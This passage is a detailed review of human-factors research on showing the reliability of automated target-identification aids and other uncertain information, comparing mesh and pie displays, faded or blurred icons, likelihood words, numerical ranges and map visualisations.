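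| Random mesh | One square patch, divided into a 10 by 10 grid, with 80 cells chosen at random and coloured red. | A solid red patch for the identification. Apart from it, a 10 by 10 grid in neutral colours with 80 random cells filled. |

At 60%, the red slice in the integrated pie would shrink to a little over half the disc. The integrated mesh would have 60 red cells and look much more broken up.

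In Experiment 1, participants used the displays while engaging targets in simulated combat. In Experiment 2, they briefly viewed still scenes from the simulation, so they had less control over how long they looked.

Participants relied on the aid more appropriately with the integrated displays than with the separated ones. They also told friends from enemies better (higher sensitivity) with the mesh than with the pie. In Experiment 2, the effects on sensitivity appeared only at the lower reliability levels. Bryant's summary of the project's display experiment, written two years earlier, reports the same directions of effect for reliance and sensitivity. It describes the format that raised sensitivity as a graphical element that degrades as reliability falls, which resembles the blurred and faded icons that other researchers have tried on radar screens.

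Better reliance and better sensitivity are different benefits, and a calculation suggests how they might compare. Suppose the same soldier has a d′ of 1.5 and equal costs, and that half of the "unknowns" carry a value of 90% and half carry 60%. With a single cutoff suited to the 75% average, the soldier gets about 82% of them right. Adjusting the cutoff perfectly to each value raises this to about 85%. Keeping the single cutoff but improving d′ from 1.5 to 1.75 also gives about 85%. In this example, a modest gain in sensitivity would therefore help as much as perfect reliance, which would add only two percentage points or so.

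### Why the mesh might help people see the target

The mesh result is odd at first sight. Among "unknown" figures that carry the same value, the display looks alike for friends and enemies. Reading it correctly tells the soldier how readily to fire, but it can't tell one figure from another. If the mesh improves sensitivity within a level, it must do so in some other way, most likely by leaving people more time or attention for the figure itself. (If the score also includes figures that the aid identified as friends, fewer confusions between the aid's two answers would raise it too.)

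A mesh might demand less attention than a pie because people can take in the overall colour of a textured patch at a glance, perhaps without looking straight at it. To read a pie, they have to find the edges of a slice and judge its angle. A mesh at 60% also looks disorderly, which may prompt a second look at the target. At 95%, a mesh is nearly solid and a pie is nearly full, so the two formats look more alike, which would explain why Experiment 2 found the effect only at lower confidence levels.

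The pattern could also be statistical. Out of 50 "unknowns" at 90%, only five are friends, compared with 20 at 60%. One extra mistake about a friend therefore changes the false-alarm rate by 20 percentage points at 90% and by five at 60%. This makes sensitivity scores less precise at high reliability, so an experiment may miss a real difference there. People also have less reason to study the target when the aid is nearly always right.

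Another possible explanation is that participants may have noticed the mesh more often, because a patch of mixed colours stands out more than the pie's neat disc. Salience alone would more easily explain better use of the displayed value than better discrimination of the targets, since a conspicuous patch draws attention away from the target. An experimenter could test this by making the pie equally conspicuous, for example with a brighter outline, and tracking where people look.

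### Does putting the information together explain the better reliance?

The proposed explanation for the integrated displays' advantage is the proximity compatibility principle, which Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell set out in 1995. Under this principle, information that people must combine should appear close together or in a single object. Information they use separately should stay apart, because a combined object makes it harder to attend to one feature alone.

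A soldier facing an "unknown" has to combine the identification with its reliability. With a separated display, the soldier has to find and read the two separately, then put them together. An integrated display shows them already combined, for example as a patch that is four-fifths red. The principle predicts better decisions with the integrated display, and Neyedli and colleagues found that people using it relied on the aid more appropriately.

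But the soldier also has to combine both pieces of information with how the figure looks, and an integrated symbol in the corner of a scope is still away from the figure. If the principle is right, moving the symbol next to the figure should help further, although it may then cover the clothing or weapon that the soldier needs to see.

Two simpler explanations predict the same result. One is that a separated display requires an extra eye movement, which takes a fraction of a second and moves the eyes off the target. If so, the advantage should nearly disappear when the two parts of a separated display are close enough to read in one glance, and it should shrink when people have plenty of time.

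The other possible explanation is that a busy participant using a separated display can read "unknown" and never look at the reliability. With an integrated symbol, anyone who reads the identification has at least seen the proportion. Asking participants after a shot what value the display had shown would help distinguish this explanation from the proximity principle. If users of the separated display can't say, they probably skipped the value. If they can say but still fail to adjust their firing, they had trouble combining it with the rest of the display.

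Some evidence from a military map display favours the second of these simpler explanations. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* compares two ways of presenting probabilities in a simulated operation. Always-visible labels gave users the best understanding of the situation and ensured that they read all the relevant probabilities without having to hover over anything. The sample was small, and the users were reading a map during pauses in the action rather than aiming a weapon. Still, a designer can make confidence hard to miss without merging it into the symbol.

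Under the principle, integration can hinder tasks that need only one of the two pieces of information. A commander may want to count all the "unknowns" on a screen, or a technician may want to check whether the transponders are failing. A firing decision always needs both pieces, so an experiment built around firing decisions favours integration and can't reveal its drawbacks for these other tasks.

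### Would it work for soldiers?

The experiments in Bryant's project used a simulator adapted from the computer game *Unreal Tournament*. Bryant values the control this gave but acknowledges its lack of realism. The researchers also planned to test their models of decision making in the field, but never did, because organisers of military exercises were reluctant to change their plans enough for a controlled comparison. They considered a 2008 exercise at a Florida air base, but it offered no direct way to measure the relevant decisions.

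Soldiers may also have a different response bias when they use the display. In another of the project's experiments, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village after reading a short briefing. When the briefing described a general threat, they reported more hostile contacts. Their false alarms rose slightly, a marginally significant change, and their hits did not increase significantly. The same 60% mesh might therefore lead to more shots at friends after an alarming briefing than after a calm one, and a unit that expects an ambush might need a different design or more training than students in a laboratory.

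Tests with trained soldiers have examined related aids but have not repeated the comparison of four displays. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a live-fire study from 2003, twelve military police soldiers fired rifles fitted with an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable, while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability had significant effects. According to the Army's report of the trial, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification* (2003), the soldiers did not miss significantly more threats, and the aid did not slow their reactions by any practical amount. The trial did not compare ways of showing the aid's confidence.

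Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, gave soldiers an aid that highlighted possible targets and was sometimes more likely to detect one kind of target than another. If the aid highlights enemies more often than friends, a highlight is evidence that a figure is an enemy. The soldiers adjusted their cutoff in the right direction, but by less than the ideal amount. An integrated confidence display is meant to reduce this kind of shortfall, and the result suggests that it isn't confined to untrained participants.

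A more compelling symbol can also make errors worse. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, had 56 people search for objects while wearing an augmented-reality headset. Some searched with an arrow pointing to the target, others with a small map of its position or a picture of it. For one group, the cue was wrong 17% of the time. The arrow and the map helped more than the picture, but when cues were wrong, people blindly followed the most effective one more often than the others.

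None of those cues showed its own confidence. A mesh that breaks up at low confidence might have warned people to check, but only if the confidence value was right. If a unit's transponders start to fail and the display still shows "unknown" as a nearly solid red patch, a soldier with an integrated symbol has no plain "unknown" to fall back on.

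## Can a degraded or transparent icon replace a number?

The random mesh shows low confidence by breaking up a patch of colour. Designers can also show low confidence by blurring the target symbol, breaking its lines, fading it or blending it with the symbol for the other possible identity. If people can read such an icon well enough, the display would not need a numeral, which would save a lot of reading on a radar screen with dozens of contacts.

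Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, tested this in two studies. In the first, participants were able to sort, order and rank icons from five sets, each meant to represent different levels of uncertainty about whether a radar contact was hostile or friendly. The second study used three of these sets. Participants watched a simulated radar screen and identified contacts as hostile or friendly. The screen showed either degraded icons with numerical probabilities, ordinary icons with probabilities, or degraded icons alone.

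People who had only the degraded icons did better than the others on some performance measures and equally well on the rest. In *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support*, a review for the Australian military, Chung and Wark (2016) describe decisions with icons alone as significantly better, but this omits the measures on which the displays tied. It is safer to conclude that removing the number did no harm and sometimes improved performance.

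Chung and Wark suggest that removing the number helped because the icon and the number together may have been too much information. The task may also matter. Price's students read a pie chart faster when it had a numeral beside it, but they had to identify the value. A radar operator only has to decide whether a contact is hostile or friendly, and can often do that without knowing whether the probability is 80% or 85%.

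The sorting study doesn't measure what probability people read from each icon, because a person can put a set of icons in perfect order and still take the icon for 70% to mean 90%. Chung and Wark reproduce a series of 13 icons running from hostile to friendly. If the steps are even, neighbouring icons differ by about eight percentage points, and a ranking task doesn't measure whether anyone reads them that precisely. In the later stock-buying experiments, people gave the icons much the same meanings as the designers had intended, which partly filled this gap.

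### Two meanings of a faint icon

A faded icon can stand for two different quantities, and Bisantz, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, compared them in a missile-defence game. Objects moved towards a city. Some were missiles and others were harmless birds and planes, and the player had to decide which to destroy before they arrived. The game supplied uncertain estimates of what each object was, in one of four ways:

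- a solid icon of the likeliest class
- an icon of the likeliest class, with its transparency showing how uncertain that classification was
- an icon whose transparency showed the probability that the object was a missile
- a free choice among these three, which the player could change during the game

Each version came with or without a numerical probability. Players scored highest when they could switch, and the numbers had little effect.

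The table shows why the two uses of transparency are not interchangeable. In this example, an icon's opacity equals the probability it stands for, and the missile mapping always draws a missile.

| Chance of missile / bird / plane | Likeliest class, faded by uncertainty | Probability of a missile |
|---|---|---|
| 95% / 3% / 2% | Missile, 95% opaque | Missile, 95% opaque |
| 45% / 40% / 15% | Missile, 45% opaque | Missile, 45% opaque |
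| 35% / 60% / 5% | Bird, 60% opaque | Missile, 35% opaque |
| 5% / 60% / 35% | Bird, 60% opaque | Missile, 5% opaque |
| 2% / 95% / 3% | Bird, 95% opaque | Missile, 2% opaque |

An icon can fade as the object becomes less likely to be a missile, or as the aid becomes less certain of the object's most likely class. A nearly invisible icon marks an object that is almost certainly harmless under the first mapping, but one the aid could not identify under the second. A player who learned the first mapping and was then given the second would ignore the objects that most needed checking.

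The class mapping also loses information. It shows the third and fourth rows as the same faded bird, although the object in the third row is seven times as likely to be a missile. If letting a missile through is ten times as bad as wasting a shot, the player should fire when the chance of a missile is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, which means firing at the third-row object but not the fourth. This problem doesn't occur when there are only two possible identities, because a contact that is 80% likely to be friendly must be 20% likely to be hostile, but it does occur when a contact could also be civilian.

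The missile mapping has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't distinguish a probable bird from a probable plane. Switching may have worked best because players could scan for threats with one mapping and use the other to see what a doubtful object probably was. Players may also have gained by dropping whichever display they disliked, and the scores can't separate these explanations. Switching also takes an extra action, which is easy in a computer game but harder for someone holding a rifle in both hands. Chung and Wark advise caution about letting people move between displays, citing an experiment in which people with more detailed information made worse decisions but thought they had done better.

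The timing of players' shots is better evidence that transparency can replace a number. When players could see the probabilities, either as transparency or as numerals, they engaged objects farther from the city and at a lower probability of being a missile. Whether firing earlier is wise again depends on the penalties for a missed missile and a wasted shot.

### The challenge from the cockpit

Kolbeinsson (2013) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Visualising uncertainty in aircraft cockpits*, a thesis from the University of Skövde in Sweden. Subjects flew a flight simulator while reading the level of uncertainty from icons, and rated their confidence in each reading. Two icon sets came from earlier research and used degradation. Kolbeinsson designed a third, in which the icon's shape and colour changed with each level.

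Subjects read the shape-changing icons far more accurately than the degraded ones and felt slightly surer of their readings. Their readings of the degraded icons also varied more. They made more errors with the degraded icons even without time pressure or distractions, so at least some of the difficulty must come from the icons themselves.

In the thesis, Kolbeinsson also argues that problems in the research behind the two older sets call its general approach into question and make degradation a doubtful choice for showing uncertainty in any situation.

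This criticism is partly fair, because sorting icons means comparing them with one another, whereas a pilot may see one icon at a time and have to judge it from memory. A slightly blurred icon is easy to place between a sharp one and a very blurred one, but much harder to place alone. Separate shapes don't have this problem, because people can learn them as they learn letters. Sorting results therefore don't show that people can read degraded icons precisely.

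But the flight results don't overturn those from the radar screen and the missile game, because Kolbeinsson measured how accurately people read a level, while the other two experiments measured what people did with it. Mistaking 80% for 90% changes the decision only when the threshold for acting lies between the two, as it might under a strict rule of engagement.

The comparison also favours the new icons because they changed in both shape and colour, so their advantage may not come from shape alone. A fairer test would add the same colours to the degraded icons or remove them from the new ones. Shapes also have a practical drawback, since every level needs its own shape and the user has to learn them all. Three or four are easy to learn, but 13 would be much harder.

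### What makes a symbol look uncertain?

Degradation is attractive mainly because people might understand it without training. *Visual Semiotics & Uncertainty Visualization* (MacEachren, Roth and colleagues, 2012) tested this idea with 72 people who knew something about maps. Participants saw sets of three symbols ranging from certain to uncertain and rated how well each set expressed that range, from 1 (illogical) to 7 (logical). In the sets for uncertainty in general, the symbols differed in only one property.

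| Average rating | Properties, with the change that looked uncertain |
|---|---|
| Above 5 | Fuzziness (fuzzier), location (further from the centre), lightness (lighter) |
| Between 4 and 5 | Arrangement (less orderly), size (smaller), transparency (more obscured) |
| Below 4 | Colour saturation, hue, orientation, shape |

Participants found a fuzzy symbol a logical sign of uncertainty, but not a sharp one. The low rating for saturation (how vivid a colour is) was surprising because cartographers had often recommended it. Chung and Wark cite several other studies in which saturation performed poorly, and one in which users preferred it anyway.

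Hue and shape, the two properties that Kolbeinsson's successful icons used, are both in the bottom group. The results are compatible because the ratings measured which symbols suggest uncertainty by themselves, while the flight experiment tested which symbols people can tell apart and name. Drivers easily read a stop sign because they have learned what it means, even though an octagon doesn't look like stopping. A display for trained soldiers can use symbols they have learned, but a display for the public may have to use symbols whose meaning people can guess.

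Even a backwards mapping can work if people know what it means. Chung and Wark describe a study in which people chose sites for a conservation area and an airport from maps that showed uncertainty. On one kind of map, lighter colours meant more certain information, the reverse of what MacEachren's raters found logical. This kind of map still improved decisions about the conservation area, which was the easier choice, but not about the airport.

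MacEachren and colleagues also tested how well 30 people could pick the less certain of two map regions, each with nine symbols. Participants were about equally accurate and fast with fuzziness and lightness. In this test, as in the ratings, the symbols showed only uncertainty. The researchers list as an open question what works best when one symbol has to show both the information and its uncertainty, as a degraded target icon does.

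Guo, Huang and Laidlaw (2015) studied this problem with network diagrams in *Representing Uncertainty in Graph Edges*. Each line's width, hue or saturation showed its strength, and its lightness, fuzziness, graininess or transparency showed its certainty. Twenty students had a few seconds to judge either strength or certainty while ignoring the other.

Fuzziness, graininess and transparency were good signs of certainty, and people read them about equally well whichever property showed the strength. But they made the strength harder to read. Fuzziness interfered most with judgements of width, and transparency with judgements of hue. In the version with clearly different levels, people judged width about 22% more accurately when lightness showed the certainty than when fuzziness did.

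Military displays commonly show hostile units in red and friendly ones in blue. A faded red symbol looks pink on a pale map and brown on a dark screen, so a soldier may see that the aid is unsure but have more trouble seeing what it is unsure about. This problem is probably smaller than in the network diagrams, where the hues ran only from green to blue. Red and blue are much easier to tell apart, and a thick symbol shows its colour better than a thin line. Giving each identity a different outline would also help, provided the outline is still readable when blurred.

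### Blur, transparency and colour against text

Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) compared blur, transparency and colour with a written statement of confidence in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*. Across three experiments, 923 members of the public played the operator of an electricity grid in an area with high fire risk. They saw charts of wind speed with a shaded band for the next hour's forecast, and decided for each chart whether to cut the power in case the wind passed 50 miles per hour.

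Most of the charts also showed whether the forecasters had low, medium or high confidence in their prediction. The forecasters were human experts rating their own forecast, and no decision aid recommended what to do. The experiments therefore provide evidence of how people understand a visual sign of confidence, but less evidence of how they would rely on an aid.

Players earned a bonus of five cents for each correct decision. They lost two cents whenever they cut the power and ten when they left it on in dangerous wind. With these amounts, cutting the power earns more on average than leaving it on once the chance of dangerous wind passes 35%.

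The first experiment used text alone. When the caption reported low confidence, people cut the power more often at a 25% risk and less often at 50% and 75%, as if low confidence meant the risk was closer to an even chance. But the outcomes in the game followed the percentages in the charts, so this reaction moved people away from the best choice at all three levels. When the researchers report that a visual format works like text, they mean that it influences decisions in a similar way, which in this game did not improve them.

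The second experiment paired the caption with a blurred, transparent or coloured symbol. The third showed the confidence on the forecast band itself, without the caption, so only the third tests whether a picture can replace words. Colour and transparency on the band had much the same effect as text, as did colour and blur in the separate symbols.

When the risk was low, people responded more cautiously to low confidence shown by transparent symbols in the second experiment, or by blur around the band in the third, than to low confidence shown in the other formats. These two formats made less difference at higher risks. About 78 people used each format, so smaller differences among the other formats could have gone unnoticed.

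The players also rated what each format suggested to them. They associated the colour scale, which ran from green for high confidence to red for low, with danger much more than they did the other formats. Someone who cuts the power on seeing red may be reacting to an apparent hazard instead of to the forecasters' doubts. The confusion would be worse on a combat display, because a red mark on a friendly symbol could mean either "probably friendly, but check" or "enemy".

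Blur caused a problem before the experiment began, because blurring the edge of a band makes it look wider, so it seems to cover a larger range of wind speeds. If the blurred edge crosses the 50-mile line, a reader may think the forecast includes dangerous wind. The same confusion could arise on a map, where a blurred contact may suggest that the target's location is uncertain when the uncertainty is about its identity.

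Fygenson and colleagues avoided this by leaving the band sharp and surrounding it with grey "fog" that darkened as confidence fell. People found the fog a less natural sign of uncertainty than a blurred symbol, but a more natural sign of danger. The researchers suggest that the dark edge may have looked more solid or more serious. If so, the fog made people cautious partly because it looked threatening.

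### When the uncertain target is the hardest to see

Fading an icon makes it look uncertain partly by making it harder to see. *On Varying the Detectability of Symbols to Encode Data Uncertainty*, a University of Wisconsin thesis, argues that researchers who varied the size or brightness of symbols also changed how easily people noticed them, without treating this as a separate factor. It hypothesizes that people without a legend take more noticeable symbols to be more certain. Ratings collected by MacEachren and colleagues fit this hypothesis, since fuzzier, lighter and smaller symbols looked less certain, and all three are harder to see on a light background.

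Fading uncertain data is a reasonable convention for a map of soil types, where the reader should give doubtful data less weight. In combat identification, doubtful contacts often need more attention. Suppose all errors are equally bad and a second look always settles who the target is. Checking 100 contacts identified with 95% confidence then prevents about five errors, while checking 100 identified with 55% confidence prevents about 45. The second group deserves far more attention, but fading makes it less visible.

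An icon's difference in brightness from the background is proportional to its opacity, so an icon at 55% opacity has only 58% of the contrast of one at 95%. People may still notice the fainter icon easily on a plain screen, but it could become invisible through a headset against a sunlit wall, where even a solid icon has little contrast. Gardony and colleagues raised a similar concern about blurring the box around a soldier's target.

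Using opacity to show the probability of a threat is safer, because the faintest icons are then the least likely to be dangerous. But it still fails when a small chance matters. With the penalties in the earlier example, the player should fire at any object with more than a 9% chance of being a missile. That includes an object with a 20% chance, whose icon would have only a fifth of the full contrast.

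Good average performance with faded icons would not rule out this danger. In the radar task and the missile game, participants' only task was to deal with the icons, while a pilot or a soldier has other things to look at. The objects in the game also moved, which makes a faint icon easier to notice. With the network diagrams, students were about 20% less accurate at finding one line with a particular value than at comparing the overall appearance of two diagrams. This suggests that a format can give a good general impression of how uncertain a scene is and still leave a single doubtful target hard to find.

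Designers can reduce the risk of users missing a faint icon by setting a minimum opacity. For example, confidence from 50% to 100% could correspond to opacity from 60% to 100%. Every icon would then keep at least 60% of its contrast, but a ten-point change in confidence would change the opacity by only eight points, so neighbouring levels would be harder to tell apart. A higher minimum would make icons easier to see but leave a smaller range of opacity for showing confidence.

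Another solution is to keep the symbol solid and fade something around it. Chung and Wark describe an air-defence experiment by Riveiro and colleagues, in which semi-transparent circles showed the uncertain position of aircraft and line thickness showed the accuracy of values such as altitude. Twenty-two experienced air traffic operators were split into two groups, one with these marks and one without. Those with the marks needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification and labelled more targets as hostile or suspect. The second result could reflect better detection or just a greater readiness to call things hostile. The marks showed uncertainty about position and measurements, so the experiment supports the general layout more than any particular way of showing doubt about identity.

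A symbol could also show confidence through location, without any fading. MacEachren's participants rated location among the three best properties, with a mark further from the centre looking less certain. A target symbol could have a small ring beside it, with a dot in the middle at high confidence and near the edge at low confidence. The dot would be equally visible at every level, as the coloured cells of a random mesh are. The ring and dot would add some clutter, and soldiers might think the dot's direction from the centre shows something, such as where the target is heading.

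## How do likelihood words compare with numbers and pictures?

A likelihood word such as "probable" is equally legible at every confidence level, whereas a faded icon gets harder to see as confidence falls. People need no training to recognise the word as a statement about probability, but they attach very different probabilities to the same word.

| Word | Readings | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| "Remote chance" | 5% to 65% | Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets |
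| "Possible" | 10% to 60% | British analysts |
| "Possible", in Dutch | 20% to 70% | Dutch speakers |
| "Likely" | 50% to 99% | Participants in a 1986 study |
| "Likely", of an avalanche | Below 10% to 100% | Users of avalanche forecasts |

Dhami, Witt and De Werd measured the first of these ranges in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (2025), which also reports the next two from earlier research. The fourth appears in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), and the last comes from a Scottish study, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*.

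One unusual reader can widen a range like this, so the typical spread is more informative. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 924 members of the public what the writers of intelligence reports meant by four such words. Readings of "likely" averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 13 points, so many readers would put it near 60% and many others near 85%. Readings of "unlikely" averaged 29% and varied more, with a standard deviation of 21 points.

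An average can also be misleading when people read a word in two different ways. In one study, readings of "possible" clustered around 5% and 55%, so the midpoint of 30% would describe neither group. People also don't always agree on which words mean a higher probability. British intelligence uses "remote chance" for probabilities up to 5% and "highly unlikely" for somewhat higher ones. But the median reading among the Dutch analysts and cadets was 30% for "remote chance" and 10% for "highly unlikely".

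### What shifts the meaning of a word

Ten of the 19 professional forecasters in the avalanche study took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One thought that "triggering is likely" meant an avalanche on 8 slopes out of 100. This may be because avalanches are rare, so forecasters may regard even a 10% chance as high. Similarly, on a patrol where one figure in fifty is an enemy, a soldier might call a figure "likely hostile" at 30%, because that is fifteen times the usual chance.

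Wintle and colleagues note from earlier research that how people interpret likelihood words also depends on how severe or memorable the consequences are. They add that weather forecasters learn to pair particular phrases with particular numbers, but their interpretations vary as much as anyone else's when the context changes.

Likelihood words can also imply a recommendation. In one experiment, nearly three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would work as when told its success was "quite uncertain", although a separate group gave the two phrases the same numerical probability. The first phrase directs attention to success and the second to failure. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words conveyed these implicit recommendations more clearly than they conveyed the probability,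 while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. If a decision aid labels one figure "enemy, possible" and another "enemy, not certain", the wording may make a soldier more willing to fire at the first, even when the aid is equally confident about both.

### Two operators and one threshold

Suppose an aid labels a person "probable enemy". Operator A takes this to mean a 60% chance and operator B an 85% chance. Both know that shooting a friend is three times as bad as sparing an enemy, which means they should fire only when the chance of an enemy is above 75%. So operator A holds fire and operator B shoots.

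To see how much this matters, suppose the aid uses "probable" for any confidence from 55% to 80%, its calls are spread evenly over that range, and its confidence is calibrated. Sparing an enemy counts as a loss of 1 and shooting a friend as a loss of 3.

| Response to "probable enemy" | Average loss per call |
|---|---|
| Always hold fire (operator A) | 0.675 |
| Always fire (operator B) | 0.975 |
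| See the exact percentage and fire only above 75% | 0.655 |

An exact percentage would save operator A 0.02 per call and operator B 0.32. In this example, nearly all the loss comes from misreading the word, and very little comes from the breadth of the range it covers. The breadth would matter more if the threshold were near the middle of the range. The small effect of breadth fits the experiments on graded alarms, in which a few levels worked about as well as many.

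The operators still disagree after combining the word with the earlier glimpse that favoured friend by 3 to 1. With equal penalties, operator A concludes that the figure is probably a friend, and operator B concludes that it is probably an enemy.

### Why advisers give words and users want numbers

People tend to prefer words when they have to state a probability and numbers when they have to act on one. Erev and Cohen (1990), in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, called this the preference paradox. For example, an analyst may want a percentage from a colleague but then tell a commander that an event is "likely".

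*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) collects several explanations for why people express probabilities in words. Work by Thomas Wallsten and others in 1993 suggests that a verbal assessment takes less effort to produce than a numerical one. Ruth Beyth-Marom suggested in 1982 that some people also like words because they are hard to check. If only five of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each an 80% chance has a poor record, but one who called them all "likely" can dispute that. Many experts also believe that their audience can't handle numbers. In one sample of tweets from the US National Weather Service, 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used words.

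The third reason is weak. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, numerical forecasts led to better decisions and greater trust than single-value forecasts, both for people with a high-school education or less and for graduates.

All of these reasons concern human advisers. A decision aid that estimates its confidence usually has a number already, so using a word saves no effort, and only the user's side of the paradox remains. A manufacturer might still favour words because nobody can test whether an aid's "probable" is calibrated until somebody defines the term.

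### Standard scales, and numbers in brackets

Intelligence agencies and scientific bodies try to fix the meaning of likelihood words by publishing scales that assign each word a range of probabilities. The scales differ, as these entries from *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* and from the American standard show.

| Scale | "Likely" | The next step up |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence | 55–80% | "Very likely", 80–95% |
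| NATO | 60–90% | "Highly likely", above 90% |
| European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) | 66–90% | "Very likely", 90–95% |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 66–100% | "Very likely", 90–100% |

An analyst who is 85% sure should write "very likely" on the American scale but "likely" on NATO's. In a joint operation, an American who reads a NATO analyst's "likely" on the American scale would think the analyst was at most 80% sure.

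A scale also works only if people look at it. Wintle and colleagues tested four ways of presenting the American scale. Participants read eight statements from real intelligence reports, two for each of "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". For each statement, they gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the reports' writers had in mind. One group saw only the words. A second could open the full scale through a link, a third could see a word's range by hovering over it, and a fourth saw the range printed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

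Wintle and colleagues scored agreement by dividing the overlap between the participant's range and the official range by the total span of the two. This penalises people for being precise. Someone who reads "likely" as 60–75% is entirely within the official 55–80% but scores only 60%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, rescored the data by the share of each participant's range that fell inside the official one.

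| Where the official range appeared | Original overlap score | Rescored overlap | Best estimates inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Behind a link | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| On hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| In brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The last column comes from the original analysis. Brackets helped far more than the other methods on every measure. Fewer than half of the people with a link or a pop-up ever used it, and agreement was only moderately better among those who did. Readers also varied less with brackets, especially for "very likely" and "very unlikely". Nobody using a gunsight can stop to open a reference table, so in practice the choice is between printing the numbers and relying on memory.

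Putting a numerical range in brackets after a likelihood word can also confuse readers. Mandel and Irwin give the example of a warning that an attack is "likely [55%-80%]". The range defines the word "likely", but a reader may think it shows how uncertain the analyst is about this particular attack. The analyst's own estimate might have been 75–85%, which spans two of the official categories.

A likelihood word may be unnecessary when its numeric range is shown. Mandel and Irwin tested this with 1,202 people, who read a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast used a word from the NATO scale, the word with its range, or the range alone. Best estimates fell inside the official range for 40% of those who saw the word alone and 69% of those who saw the range, with or without the word.

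That experiment probably exaggerates how badly words perform. Participants had to answer with a number, which is easier when a range is on the screen. Also, the forecast was that *half* of the civilians would survive or die. In the word group, 37% answered almost exactly 50%, compared with 9% and 6% in the groups that saw the range. Mandel and Irwin interpret many of these answers as "don't know", but some people may have repeated the "half" in the forecast. When Mandel and Irwin left out everyone who answered 50%, the typical readings of "likely" and "unlikely" moved into the official ranges, though the numerical formats still produced better agreement.

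In a study of cancer treatment that Mandel and Irwin describe, some people read that a side effect was "common" and could affect up to 1 in 10 patients, while others saw only the figure. Both groups overestimated the risk, but those who also saw the word overestimated it by much more. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that researchers consistently criticise using likelihood words alone.

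Designers can also fit the scale to its readers by choosing words whose usual meanings barely overlap. Dhami and colleagues recommend that Britain drop "realistic possibility", which officially means 40% to 50% but was typically read as 60% by their participants. Analysts can also get used to numbers. Between 2004 and 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit added scores out of ten to its likelihood words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The head of the unit reported that staff resisted at first, partly because the scores looked more scientific than they were, but later accepted them and paid closer attention to their judgements.

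### Words against dark and thick lines

The experiments on scales compared words with numbers, whereas Dhami and colleagues compared words with pictures, using 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Each participant saw three charts in which lines linked 12 people to a central point, and judged how likely each person was to belong to an insurgent group. The lines were labelled with words in one chart, varied from white to black in another and varied in thickness in the third. The charts had no legend, and the instructions attributed them to three human analysts, not to a machine.

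| Measure | Words | Darkness | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who read the scale in the usual direction | 98% | 81% | 93% |
| Rise in the estimate for each 10-point rise in the intended probability | 8.0 points | 7.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Same answer when a line appeared a second time | 84% | 63% | 54% |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest reading | 64 points | 56 points | 53 points |

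Words did significantly better than thickness on the second and third measures, but not significantly better than darkness. The gap between the highest and lowest readings did not differ reliably between formats. The difference in repeated answers was small, as second answers differed from first ones by an average of three points with words and five with thickness.

So the pictures were roughly as vague as the words, which is a fairly good result for pictures that came without instructions or practice. But about a fifth of participants took darker lines to mean a lower probability, and the second measure favored the pictures by ignoring the direction of these readings. On a target display, this would be a serious mistake, since near-certainty would look like near-impossibility. A legend should prevent most such errors. Another limitation is that the participants were Dutch speakers reading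 English words. No chart used numbers, so the experiment can't show whether a percentage would have done better than all three.

### Pictures for submarine commanders

Pictures have a clearer advantage when the uncertainty is about a location. By listening alone, a submarine's crew can tell the direction of another vessel but has to infer its distance, speed and course. In 1994, Kirschenbaum and Arruda found that people located a submarine significantly more accurately when an ellipse showed where it might be than when text described the uncertainty.

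Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2013), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, followed this up with 15 US submarine officers. Seven taught tactics and counted as experts, while eight taught other subjects, such as navigation. This time the uncertain advice came from computer algorithms, which estimated the other vessel's position. The officers manoeuvred their own submarine to improve the estimate and decided when it was good enough to fire a torpedo. They solved one problem with the range of possible solutions drawn on maps and plots, and another with the solutions listed in a table.

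The chance of a hit was 80% with the pictures and 62% with the table. Experts did equally well with both. Non-experts hit 75% of the time with the pictures, close to the experts' 84%, and did much worse with the table. With the table, officers also made more remarks that went beyond what was on the screen, such as working out the vessel's distance themselves. Kirschenbaum and colleagues took this as a sign of extra mental effort.

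They explain the result by how well the display matched the problem. Finding a vessel is a spatial task, and a drawn area means the officer doesn't have to turn columns of figures into a mental map. An earlier experiment on predicting a ship's arrival time found a similar benefit from animation, which matches a problem about time. But deciding whether a target is a friend or an enemy involves neither space nor time, so this principle doesn't favour a picture for showing confidence in a target's identity.

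The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The pictures contained somewhat more information than the table, because they graded all the possible solutions while the table listed only the most likely ones. The reported tests were significant, but the percentages come from only a few dozen attempts. With so few attempts, a gap between 80% and 62% could easily arise by chance in a simple comparison. The officers also took about ten minutes over each problem, far longer than a soldier has.

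### Icon arrays against frequencies

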